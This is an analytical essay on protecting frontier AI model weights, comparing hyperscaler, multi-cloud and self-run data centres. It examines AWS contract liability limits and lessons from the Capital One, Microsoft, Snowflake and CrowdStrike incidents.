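The first argument for renting is that a large cloud provider can spread fixed security costs over many customers. A team that studies how foreign intelligence services break in costs about the same whether it protects one building or three hundred, and so does the design of a security chip. Amazon could afford Nitro's special cards and machine-checked proofs because it spread the cost over its whole cloud business. RAND thought that adequate protection for frontier weights would take investment well beyond what AI companies were on course to make, which strengthens the case for sharing the cost.

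Size helps a cloud provider less with guards than with hardware and intelligence, because a provider with 300 buildings needs roughly 300 times as many guards as a provider with one. A frontier developer also often fills a building by itself, so there are no other tenants to share the guards with. A three-to-one advantage for a hyperscaler is therefore plausible for hardware and intelligence, but much less plausible for keeping a recruited technician away from the racks (case C).

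Published budgets give only limited evidence on whether large clouds are safer. In August 2021 the White House announced that Microsoft would spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years and Google $10 billion. Those sums include security products for customers, and neither company said how much it spends on guarding data centres. The largest AI developers now have large budgets too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A security budget equal to one per cent of those commitments would be about $8 billion over the life of the contracts. A developer of that size can pay for its own specialists, but they would still need years to build what Amazon already has.

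Government work is better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Gov, a version of its model that runs on AWS Secret Cloud and AWS Top Secret Cloud, which Amazon operates for classified US government work. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and has to connect from an accredited network. The US government therefore trusts a hyperscaler with secrets that foreign states badly want, and no developer's own site has a comparable record.

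But these clouds are safer partly because so few people can use them, and a commercial service can't copy that. The most valuable weights were also in less restricted buildings. The most capable Claude Gov model at the time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's ordinary commercial platforms served the stronger Opus 4.6.

Hyperscalers have faced state attackers for much longer than AI developers have, but experience doesn't guarantee success. In 2023, a Chinese group forged logins to the email of Microsoft's customers. A hyperscaler also has a whole cloud business to lose if customers stop trusting it. That is a reason to trust it over a small host, but not over the developer, which has at least as much at stake because its models are most of what it owns.

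Renting from a cloud provider of any size also means that few people have both physical access to the servers and the key to decrypt the data on them. A developer's engineer may hold the key but can't enter the building, where the provider's technicians work without it. A company that runs its own data centres has to create that separation among its own staff, who share managers and may share an identity system.

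### What concentration costs

One flaw in a large cloud provider's virtualization layer (case B) or one stolen signing key (case D) can also expose thousands of its customers. An attacker can steal from a developer through a weakness they found while looking for something else.

A shared provider is also a more valuable target. Suppose, for illustration, that getting into a provider's lowest layers unnoticed costs a state $500 million, and that each frontier model is worth $300 million to that state. The attack is then worthwhile against a provider hosting two models but not against one hosting a single model. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave each serve both Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared provider therefore has to spend part of what it saves through scale on defending against the extra attackers it attracts. This reasoning applies less to the strongest states, which RAND expects to build whole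 operations around a single victim. If one model already justifies the attack, hosting a second adds little to the danger for the first.

### Newer clouds and uneven maturity

Much of the new capacity comes from providers other than Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three compared so far. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blogger's summary of the company's second Risk Report, lists three reasons Anthropic gave why protecting weights will get harder. First, new computing capacity is coming from providers whose security maturity is uneven. Second, models are improving faster than defences, and so are the attackers who use them. Third, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic vets customers more closely and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers.

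Anthropic didn't name the less mature providers. It also redacted caveats on six of its ten security controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether a control works less well at some providers than at others.

The admission still matters a good deal, because Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to speak well of its suppliers and has seen more of their security than the public has. It also weakens the general case for renting, because economies of scale and decades of practice are arguments for renting from three particular companies, and a developer that rents from another provider doesn't get those advantages.

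Public evidence about the newer hosts mostly concerns money and speed. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, which it said it chose for its "exceptional agility" in delivering power quickly. Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. TeraWulf and CoreWeave both began as cryptocurrency miners, and a thief who gets inside a mining facility can steal little besides the machines.

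However, how long a company has been a cloud provider is a poor guide to its security. SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic from two clusters of data centres, is new to renting out computers, but it has launched military satellites for years and so has long had to protect secrets from foreign states. Specialist clouds can also be simpler. Renting whole servers avoids the attack in case B, though those servers may have nothing like Nitro.

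Pressure to open quickly discourages careful checks at any new site. Vaughan reported in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic was pushing its partners to speed up $530 billion of leasing deals, because every server it switches on sooner could be extremely profitable. Spending a month inspecting a site before loading the weights means losing a month of sales. The harm from skipping the inspection is uncertain, and much of it would fall on other people.

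### The developer's own sites

A developer that ran its own data centres could choose the guards, search the building and decide who may open a rack. It would also remove the incentive problem between developer and cloud provider, since one company would fill both roles. Anthropic is moving in this direction. San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* (2026) relayed a June report that the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres, which it planned to operate itself.

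In practice, these sites involve other companies. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Anthropic announced a partnership in August with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, a Singaporean state investor. Funds run by Macquarie will jointly own Theseus Infrastructure with GIC. Theseus will develop and operate data centres that serve only Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay rent. The partners did not disclose the number of sites, their locations or their opening dates. At other sites, the chips also have a separate owner. Dina cited a Bloomberg report of a $35 billion loan to lease chips at five data centres.

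A dedicated building has no other tenants, and a developer that commissions one can specify its walls, cameras and entrances before construction. But the developer may not control who works there day to day. If Theseus hires the technicians, Anthropic still depends on another employer's vetting, and Theseus, unlike a large cloud provider, has no cloud business built over twenty years to lose if that vetting fails.

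Anthropic's experience is mainly in protecting software and accounts. None of the ten controls it described in February 2026 concerns a building, which made sense while its providers handled the guards and locks. A company that secures its own buildings needs different skills, which Anthropic is still acquiring. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. It said both areas matter more as it builds more data centres and uses more bare machines.

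Anthropic aims to achieve a strong majority of the goals on that security list by July 2027. It expected the Fluidstack sites to open throughout 2026, so some may hold model weights before the work is finished. Those sites may still be safe, since Anthropic may have put the most important measures in place first, but the schedule gives less reason to expect self-run sites to be safer from the day they open.

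The same roadmap includes a more ambitious project, a mock research environment under extreme security. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. It also planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. However, it had mostly tested how much the restrictions slowed people down, and had not focused on making physical security equally strong. Amazon had already been running Claude in classified clouds for months.

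### Several providers at once

Habryka's post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the premise that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. If the developer uses several providers, its weights are at most as secure as the least secure one. Anthropic makes much the same point in its roadmap, which describes security as being about the strength of the weakest link.

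One weak host can add a lot of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer and four providers each have an independent 1% chance per year of letting a state steal the weights. The chance that at least one fails in a year is 4.9%. Adding a fifth provider with a 5% chance nearly doubles the risk, to 9.7%, even if that provider runs only a small part of the service. Real failures aren't independent. Attackers look for the weakest host, so it matters more than this calculation suggests. Providers that buy the same chips share some flaws (case E), so adding another of them brings less new risk from those flaws.

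Investors see the same arrangement as a strength. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella interviewed Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thought Anthropic had more room for error than smaller developers because it had spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. His reasoning holds for delays and outages, because the other hosts keep serving users if one fails, but it doesn't apply to theft.

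Rolfes noted that when a data centre opens late, Anthropic may have to buy scarcer computing elsewhere. A developer that is short of computing will struggle to reject a host over its security, while one with spare capacity can refuse a host or leave a careless one. Spreading work across several hosts therefore gives the developer some bargaining power over each, but also gives it more hosts to monitor.

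Renting still leaves the developer with substantial security work. For example, Anthropic uses each cloud's own policy tools to block copying to outside storage, so its engineers have to build and test that control again for every provider. On bare machines rented from a specialist provider, they may have to write the tool themselves.

### Sites, people and companies

No developer publishes how many buildings hold its weights or how many people can get near them. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

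The estimate for one hyperscaler assumes ten regions, with the weights at one to three sites in each. "Several clouds" means three hyperscalers with that same layout, SpaceX's two clusters and one CoreWeave site. The developer's own sites are the dozen or so preliminary leases plus Texas and New York. They exclude Theseus, which has published no locations.

The estimate of how many people can get near the machines is based only on Anthropic's forecast of about 800 permanent jobs from the Fluidstack programme. It splits those jobs evenly between two sites, 400 each, and assumes that between a quarter and all of the workers have that access. It leaves out visiting engineers and the 2,400 construction workers, some of whom may still be building one hall while another is running.

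| Arrangement | Sites holding weights (estimate) | People with physical access (estimate) | Companies that must all perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperscaler | 10–30 | 1,000–12,000 | 2 |
| Several clouds | 33–93 | 3,300–37,000 | 6 |
| Own sites in leased buildings | About 15 | 1,500–6,000 | At least 4 |
| Own sites, wholly owned | About 15 | 1,500–6,000 | 1 |

The last column counts the developer but not chip makers. For leased buildings it counts Anthropic, Fluidstack, Theseus and TeraWulf. The estimates of people are just multiples of the estimates of sites, so they can't show whether a hyperscaler uses fewer people per building than a newcomer does.

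Developers also have some choice over how many sites they use. A developer could ask a single hyperscaler to keep its best model in three buildings, fewer than in any row of the table. Distant users would then get slower answers, and the developer would lose sales to customers who need their data kept in their own country.

Anthropic uses several clouds, which is the worst arrangement on all three counts. Its own sites will add to the rented ones for years before they replace any, since its commitment to Amazon alone runs to 2036. Of the five breach cases, a wholly owned site would remove case B and take the provider's signing key out of case D, provided the developer didn't rely on the same provider for logins. It would do little about a stolen employee login (case A). In cases C and E, the developer would take over vetting technicians and inspecting hardware, the jobs it has least practice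 in. Owning a site doesn't protect a copy of the model kept at a cloud provider, so to benefit, a developer would have to keep its most capable model off all other hosts.

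## What cloud contracts say a provider owes after a breach

A developer that keeps renting can try to use its contract to get some of the protection it would have in its own building, and compensation if the provider fails to deliver it. The default contract is the provider's standard agreement, which a customer accepts by clicking a button. AWS last updated its version, the Customer Agreement, on 1 June 2026. A customer that spends billions will normally negotiate its own terms, but the standard terms show which obligations a provider would prefer to accept.

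### What AWS promises

AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content" against unlawful access. For a developer running its own service, that content includes the model weights. The clause doesn't guarantee that the content will stay secure, so a developer whose weights were stolen would have to show that AWS's measures were unreasonable, and AWS would hold most of the evidence. The clause also sets no standard for defence against states, so AWS could argue that it did what careful cloud providers normally do.

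AWS also promises not to access or use a customer's content except to run the service or obey the law. This promise is firmer, and it would plainly cover the theft Habryka imagined, ordered by the provider's own executives. It less clearly covers a technician working for a foreign intelligence service, because AWS could reply that the technician was working against the company rather than on its behalf.

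AWS's security promise is expressly subject to a disclaimer later in the agreement, in which AWS offers its services "as is" and declines to guarantee that content "will be secure or not otherwise lost or altered". AWS must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important feature, but its listed responsibilities do not include telling a customer about a theft or letting the customer inspect a building.

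Large customers often send a supplier a security questionnaire before they sign. Under AWS's standard terms, its answers don't become part of the contract. A developer that chose AWS because of its answers about vetting technicians would need those answers written into a negotiated agreement to enforce them. AWS's separate Service Terms are part of the contract, and they override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict. They contain the Nitro commitment that Wilson cited, which may be easier to enforce than a promise of reasonable measures. The limits on what AWS pays would probably still apply.

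### What the customer can recover

Even if an AI developer proves that AWS broke its promise, the contract excludes liability for indirect losses, for lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill, and for "the value of your content". The last exclusion is especially bad for an AI developer, because its content is the most valuable thing it owns. The exclusions apply even to losses that AWS knew were possible, so warning AWS beforehand how much the weights are worth would not help.

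A liability cap then limits whatever liability is left. AWS owes at most what the customer paid, in the 12 months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it. Google Cloud also uses 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, but the clause it quotes counts the customer's fees in general, not only those for the services involved. This difference could matter a great deal in case D, where an attacker forges logins with the provider's key, because AWS doesn't charge separately for its main login service and could argue that the fees for the service at fault were zero.

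AWS makes no explicit exception to its liability limits for gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. It accepts only that the limits don't apply where the law forbids them, so courts would have to decide whether they cover gross negligence. The limits also protect the customer from claims by AWS, but they don't cover the fees the customer owes. A customer must pay those fees without deducting anything it thinks AWS owes, so a developer that sued AWS after a theft would have to keep paying during the lawsuit.

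Providers fairly routinely give customers one kind of compensation, service credits, which reduce the bill when a service has been unavailable for longer than the provider promised. Copying a model's weights leaves the model running, so the developer would get no credits for the theft.

The contract also deals with outsiders' claims through indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's legal costs and damages. AWS indemnifies its customers against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. Customers give AWS a much wider indemnity, which covers third-party claims related to their use of the services, including any activity under their accounts. Neither the cap nor the exclusions limit this indemnity.

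If people harmed with a stolen model sued AWS for poor security, AWS could ask the developer to pay for its defence and any damages, arguing that the thief had used the developer's account. The developer would answer that the claim was about AWS's own failure. The developer seems to have the better argument in case D, but in case A, where the thief stole an employee's login, AWS might well win. The developer could then owe AWS money, with no limit on the amount, even though AWS could have made the theft harder.

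The table applies the AWS terms to the five breaches, again assuming that the developer is an ordinary tenant.

| Case | The developer's position under AWS's standard terms |
|---|---|
| A: stolen employee login | Responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach of contract caused it |
| B: flaw in the virtualization layer | Must show that AWS's measures were unreasonable, which is hard if nobody knew of the flaw |
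| C: recruited technician | Must show that AWS's vetting or supervision was unreasonable |
| D: forged logins | Has a fair claim that AWS guarded its key badly, but the cap may be close to zero |
| E: altered firmware | Must show that a reasonable inspection would have found the change |

In cases B to E, a developer that wins can still recover only the losses that the agreement doesn't exclude. AWS could also point to the customer's duty to secure its content, which might include encryption under the agreement. Who pays for a copy stolen from Bedrock depends instead on the supply contract between AWS and the developer.

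### What the filings reveal about negotiated contracts

Anthropic has probably negotiated better terms than these, but its public filings don't include the contracts that would show them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits filed with the registration statement of 26 October. They include two office leases, a chip lease, a credit agreement and five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, but no agreement to host Anthropic's models.

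The financing agreements that Anthropic did file are heavily redacted. US rules let a company black out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had withheld the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. If Anthropic filed a hosting contract, it would probably try to redact the security terms too. It would have some justification, because a detailed description of a building's guards and alarms would help a thief.

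Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a technology blog, quoted the passage on Anthropic from SpaceX's May registration statement. The passage confirms the monthly price of $1.25 billion, with lower fees in May and June 2026, but doesn't mention security duties, audits, notice of a breach or a liability cap.

The securities regulator asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed the agreements themselves. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes SpaceX's reply of 1 June. A company doesn't have to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless it falls into one of four categories, such as contracts on which the business substantially depends. SpaceX argued that it did not depend on Anthropic because either side could leave with 90 days' notice, and because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. No SpaceX filing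 since its final prospectus on 12 June has named Anthropic.

Anthropic would find that argument harder to make about its hosts, since it can't sell Claude without machines to run it on, although it could point out that it has several suppliers. Other suppliers disclose even less than SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors found in July that Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic appeared in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals. Disclosure rules mainly serve investors, who want to know how much money will change hands. A clause about vetting technicians may matter more to everyone else than the price, but those rules give a company little reason to publish it.

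### A year's fees against a $60 billion loss

The SpaceX contract is large enough to show how a liability cap and exclusions work together. The price in this example is real, but the cap, the loss, and the use of AWS's exclusions in a contract with SpaceX are assumptions.

At $1.25 billion a month, 12 months' fees come to $15 billion. Suppose that someone steals Claude's weights through SpaceX's systems, that SpaceX broke its security promise, and that the theft costs Anthropic $60 billion:

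- $40 billion in lost profits and customers
- $19 billion in the lost value of the weights themselves, now that someone else has them
- $1 billion for investigating the theft, replacing keys and moving the model to other machines

If the cap were the only limit, Anthropic would recover $15 billion, a quarter of its loss. But the exclusions remove the $40 billion and the $19 billion before the cap applies. Anthropic recovers the smaller of the cap and the remaining loss:

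recovery = min(cap, total loss − excluded loss) = min(15, 60 − 59) = $1 billion

| Terms | Anthropic recovers |
|---|---|
| Cap and exclusions | $1 billion |
| Exclusions, no cap | $1 billion |
| Cap, no exclusions | $15 billion |
| Neither | $60 billion |

A developer gains nothing by negotiating only to raise or remove the liability cap. High fees have in a sense already raised it. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A cap of 12 months' fees at that rate would be about $37 billion, but Anthropic would still recover $1 billion.

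In this example, SpaceX would bear about 1.7% of Anthropic's loss, or about 24 days of fees at the lower rate. If the chance of such a theft is 1% a year, SpaceX's expected liability is $10 million a year on a contract that brings in $15 billion a year. The expected liability is even lower if Anthropic might fail to notice the theft or to prove whose fault it was.

A cap based on past fees is also lowest at the start of a contract. A host that has just opened a building for a new customer may have collected only a month or two of payments, often at a reduced rate. Without the exclusions, the developer would have the least cover during this period, when the host is likely to make more mistakes.

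### Why providers insist on limits, and why developers accept them

A provider has legitimate reasons to limit what it owes. It charges the same for a server whether the customer stores a frontier model or a shop's stock list, so one price can't cover both losses. It couldn't charge by the value of the content without learning what each customer stores, and AWS promises not to look except where it must. A single flaw could also affect thousands of customers at once, and a provider that owed them all the full value of their data might not survive. Full repayment would also create moral hazard, as in the models of refund contracts, because customers would have less reason to protect their own data.

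These reasons are weaker for a frontier developer. A provider knows when it is hosting Anthropic, and it can negotiate a separate price for the risk. In the example, full liability for a $60 billion loss with a 1% annual chance would cost SpaceX an average of $600 million a year, or 4% of the lower fee. A large provider could charge for that. Providers would still worry about a single enormous payment, particularly young hosts that borrow heavily, and the two sides would still find it hard to agree on the probability.

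Developers accept the liability limits partly because they need machines quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable long-term computing. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's computing costs equaled 58% of its revenue that quarter, up from 48% the quarter before. A company paying extra to get machines quickly can't easily delay a contract over its liability clause.

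The newer hosts also need Anthropic, because a contract with it helps them borrow. Cape Fear Advisors noted that one of them, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and quoted Elon Musk's view that lenders have almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres. Anthropic can therefore ask for a lot in return for a contract. But the lender expects Anthropic's fees to repay the loan, and won't want a clause that could make the host owe more for one theft than it collects. So a young host may readily agree to inspections but refuse a large liability.

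Compensation after a theft is also worth less to a developer than it first appears, because it doesn't bring the weights back and the host will add the expected cost of paying it to its fees. It doesn't cover the external loss either, which Anthropic has some duty to consider because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors could use that duty to justify paying for more security than the company's own losses warrant, though it doesn't require them to buy any particular amount.

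### Better terms

**A fixed payment for theft.** Many negotiated technology contracts already set a higher cap for security failures than for other disputes. As the example shows, a higher cap is useful only if the contract also lets the developer claim the losses that matter. The simplest way to do this is to fix a sum, say $5 billion, that the host owes if someone steals the weights through its systems. The developer then doesn't have to prove what the weights were worth. Courts in the United States may refuse to enforce the sum if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, but $5 billion is well below the loss in the example. The two companies would still argue about how the thief got in, and the host would have a reason not to look for thefts. The contract could weaken that incentive by setting a lower sum for thefts the host reports promptly and a higher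 one for thefts it conceals.

A developer could also ask each host what it would charge to accept a further $5 billion of liability. A host that knows its buildings are secure should charge less than one that has doubts. The comparison works only between hosts that could pay such a claim. A host close to bankruptcy might accept unlimited liability for very little, because it would never have the money to pay.

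Requiring a host to report a suspected theft within, say, 24 hours would cost it little and give the developer time to change keys and protect its other copies. Inspections would be more expensive, but developers could share them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have several hosts in common, could hire one auditor to test the guards, staff vetting and lower layers of software for both. The auditor would report to each developer only on the systems it uses. Very few people could see the full report, because it would show how to break in. The contract would also have to specify what happens after a bad result, or the host could accept the criticism and change nothing.

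A developer could withhold part of each payment until an independent team had tried to break into the provider's systems. Withholding 2% of a $1.25 billion monthly payment would put $25 million at stake each month, or $300 million a year. That is 30 times SpaceX's expected liability in the example, and it would affect the provider even if the developer never suffered or detected a theft. The contract would have to drop the standard ban on withholding fees.

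The companies already know how to write terms of this kind. Cape Fear Advisors described a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing, and a security test could be another target. But delivered computing is much easier to measure than resistance to a foreign intelligence service. A cloud provider might also prepare for the tests it expects and neglect everything else. Changing the tests often and without warning would help. Trying to bribe a technician would be a more useful test than another scan for outdated software, but harder to run fairly.

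AWS's standard agreement lets a customer end it if AWS seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. A developer with a minimum spending commitment needs more protection. As Sean explained, Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity. A better clause would cancel the rest of the commitment if the provider failed a serious security test and didn't fix the problem in time. Amazon could then lose much of its $110 billion share, far more than any likely claim for damages.

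How much a host would fear a clause that lets the developer leave depends on the market for computing. If SpaceX was right that other customers would quickly take Anthropic's place, it would lose only a few weeks or months of fees. If computing were that scarce, Anthropic would have nowhere to move its model. A right to leave is therefore worth most when computing is plentiful, and a developer would do well to negotiate it before then, while the host still wants a long commitment.

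## Who paid after past cloud breaches, and who would pay for stolen weights

Under the standard contract terms, a customer will probably bear most of the loss when its supplier's security fails. Four well-documented incidents give a rough test of this. Three were thefts of data from a cloud. The fourth was an outage, but it is relevant because the customer sued, and the case may show whether a court will enforce a cap on damages.

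| Incident | What failed | Whose duty it was | Who took the blame | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Firewall settings | Customer | Mostly the customer | Customer |
| US officials' email, 2023 | A signing key and login checks | Provider (Microsoft) | Provider | Nobody, in known fines or damages |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Logins protected only by passwords | Customer, though plaintiffs dispute this | Both | Several customers |
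| Delta, 2024 | A faulty software update | Supplier (CrowdStrike) | Supplier, and Delta for its slow recovery | Mostly Delta so far |

### Capital One and its firewall

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, who had left AWS three years earlier, copied data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The bank kept the data on AWS and had misconfigured a firewall. Thompson made the firewall request temporary login credentials from an AWS service, then used them to download the files. AWS leaves firewall settings to its customers, and it said its own infrastructure had not failed.

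US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought AWS shared the blame and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate why its credential service answered such requests when Google's and Microsoft's equivalents had protection against them. AWS released a safer version the next month, but customers had to switch it on themselves.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates Capital One, fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for moving to the cloud without properly assessing the risks. Consumers sued both Capital One and Amazon, its cloud provider. Capital One agreed to a $190 million settlement, which also ended the claims against Amazon in 2022. The breach therefore cost Capital One at least $270 million before any insurance payout. Neither company has disclosed a contribution from Amazon.

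### Microsoft and the stolen key

The theft of US officials' email is a real example of case D (forged logins). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, interviewed 20 organisations for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that a group linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. The group entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

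Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after a large outage, before it had finished building an automatic system. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government ones. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key and still didn't know nine months later.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. One of its reasons was that other large providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked, such as checking each token against a record of the tokens they had issued. In a lawsuit, a developer that had to prove its provider's measures were unreasonable would want this kind of comparison, but could not easily get one without an official inquiry.

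The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, because it had paid for a premium licence that included logs of who opened which mailbox. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and Microsoft could not supply the earlier logs because it had never collected them. The Cyber Safety Review Board told providers to stop charging extra for security logs. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock is worse off than the Commerce Department was, because it can't buy access to the account where the model runs.

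The Cyber Safety Review Board could not fine Microsoft or award damages, so the victims paid their own costs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the Board had identified. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, partway through their next investigation, so a developer whose weights were stolen because of a provider's mistake could not count on a similar inquiry.

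### Snowflake and its customers' passwords

Companies store and analyse their records in Snowflake's database service. Between April and June 2024, thieves logged in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) put the number of organisations affected at 165 or more. The consumers who sued said the customers could have prevented the thefts by requiring a second proof of identity at login. Snowflake offered that feature but let each customer decide whether to use it.

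The Snowflake breach is case A with many victims at once. Providers use the phrase "shared responsibility" to limit their duties, and under their published tables the customers would be responsible. But the plaintiffs commonly allege that Snowflake's "shared responsibility" model makes it jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* page.

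In October 2025 Judge Brian Morris let that argument go forward when he refused to dismiss the claims of consumers and financial institutions against Snowflake. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported that parents and students in Los Angeles could also pursue negligence claims. These rulings mean only that the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Snowflake said in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its annual report, that the two sides were exchanging evidence and that it could not estimate a loss. The litigation was still open in mid-2026, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) added another lawsuit to it.

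Some of Snowflake's customers have already paid. The retailer Neiman Marcus settled for $3.5 million, according to National Case Alert (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm site. The car-parts chain Advance Auto Parts also settled. Morris then dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake for good, at the request of both sides (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). Snowflake's annual report mentions no payment to them. AT&T reached a settlement in a related case in Texas.

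### Delta, CrowdStrike and the liability cap

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world and led Delta Air Lines to cancel about 7,000 flights. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) put the cost to the airline at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

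Delta Air Lines (2024) sued in a Georgia court for breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass, among other claims. *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer had already said the company owed less than $10 million. If the lawyer is right, Delta can recover at most 2% of its loss, close to the 1.7% that Anthropic would recover in the SpaceX example.

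Delta's best chance of getting more is the gross negligence claim, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike sent the update to every customer at once with almost no testing. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe found that allegation enough for the claim to proceed. The judge also let Delta argue that CrowdStrike had trespassed by updating computers that Delta had opted out of automatic updates. But CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* noted that Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond those in the contract.

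The judge has therefore not decided whether the cap holds. The two companies were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter ending in April 2026. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by the trade magazine Security Management, thought negligence would be hard to prove and warned that under most security contracts, a customer who won would have only a nominal victory.

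People who had no contract with the vendor have done worse in court. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for hotel bills, new tickets and lost wages after its outage, but a federal court dismissed the case because a law deregulating airlines overrode their claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Passengers can still pursue some claims against Delta, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

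CrowdStrike's costs have been small compared with Delta's. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and its later quarterly report show about $196 million of expenses from the incident up to April 2026, after insurance. The company also offered settlements to some customers, but the amounts were immaterial and its insurers will cover them in full.

At least one AI developer has already had a supplier breach of the kind that can lead to disputes, though a small one. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website. OpenAI said its own systems were intact and stopped using Mixpanel. The attacker took no weights, and OpenAI could drop an analytics supplier far more easily than it could drop a data centre.

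### What the cases say about incentives

In the two cases with large settlements, Capital One and Snowflake, the companies that paid were those whose customers or employees had lost data. They also had the clearest duty to prevent the theft, so it's unclear whether they paid because of fault or because of their relationship with the victims. In the Microsoft case, the cloud provider was at fault and its customers were the victims, but no court or regulator is known to have made it pay them.

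Four cases can't establish how often this happens, and these four are famous because they were large, public and well documented. They wouldn't include a provider that quietly compensated a customer or a theft that nobody noticed. Three of the four involved personal data or flights, which gave thousands of people a reason to sue. If weights were stolen, only one company would have that reason, and it might prefer to keep the theft quiet.

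The suppliers did change their products after the breaches. AWS hardened its credential service, Microsoft gave more customers its security logs at no extra charge, and Snowflake made multi-factor authentication the default for new accounts. All three acted before any court had ordered them to pay damages, so publicity and pressure from large customers seem to have mattered more than liability. But these were fairly cheap fixes to flaws that were obvious by then, so they are weak evidence about whether a provider would pay for years of closer vetting of its technicians.

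It is even harder to tell whether penalties raised security spending, because none of the companies publishes comparable budgets from before and after. In the post *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Board member Joyce (2024) described significant effort at Microsoft to remove old and insecure technology. Microsoft later said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security programme. That is a large response to a report that carried no fine, although the count is Microsoft's own. Spending is also an imperfect measure of care. Microsoft made its $20 billion pledge in 2021, the same year it stopped replacing its signing keys.

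The CrowdStrike case weakens the hope that concern for its reputation will make a provider careful. CRN found that the outage did little lasting damage to CrowdStrike's business, and the company made a profit of $27.8 million in the quarter to April 2026, against a loss of $104 million a year earlier. It might have grown faster without the outage, and it gave customers concessions to keep them. Still, customers who depend on a supplier often stay after a disaster, and AI developers depend heavily on their cloud providers.

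### Following the loss from stolen weights

If a foreign state copied the weights of a developer's best model from a rented data centre and passed them to companies in its own country, several groups would suffer losses, with different chances of compensation.

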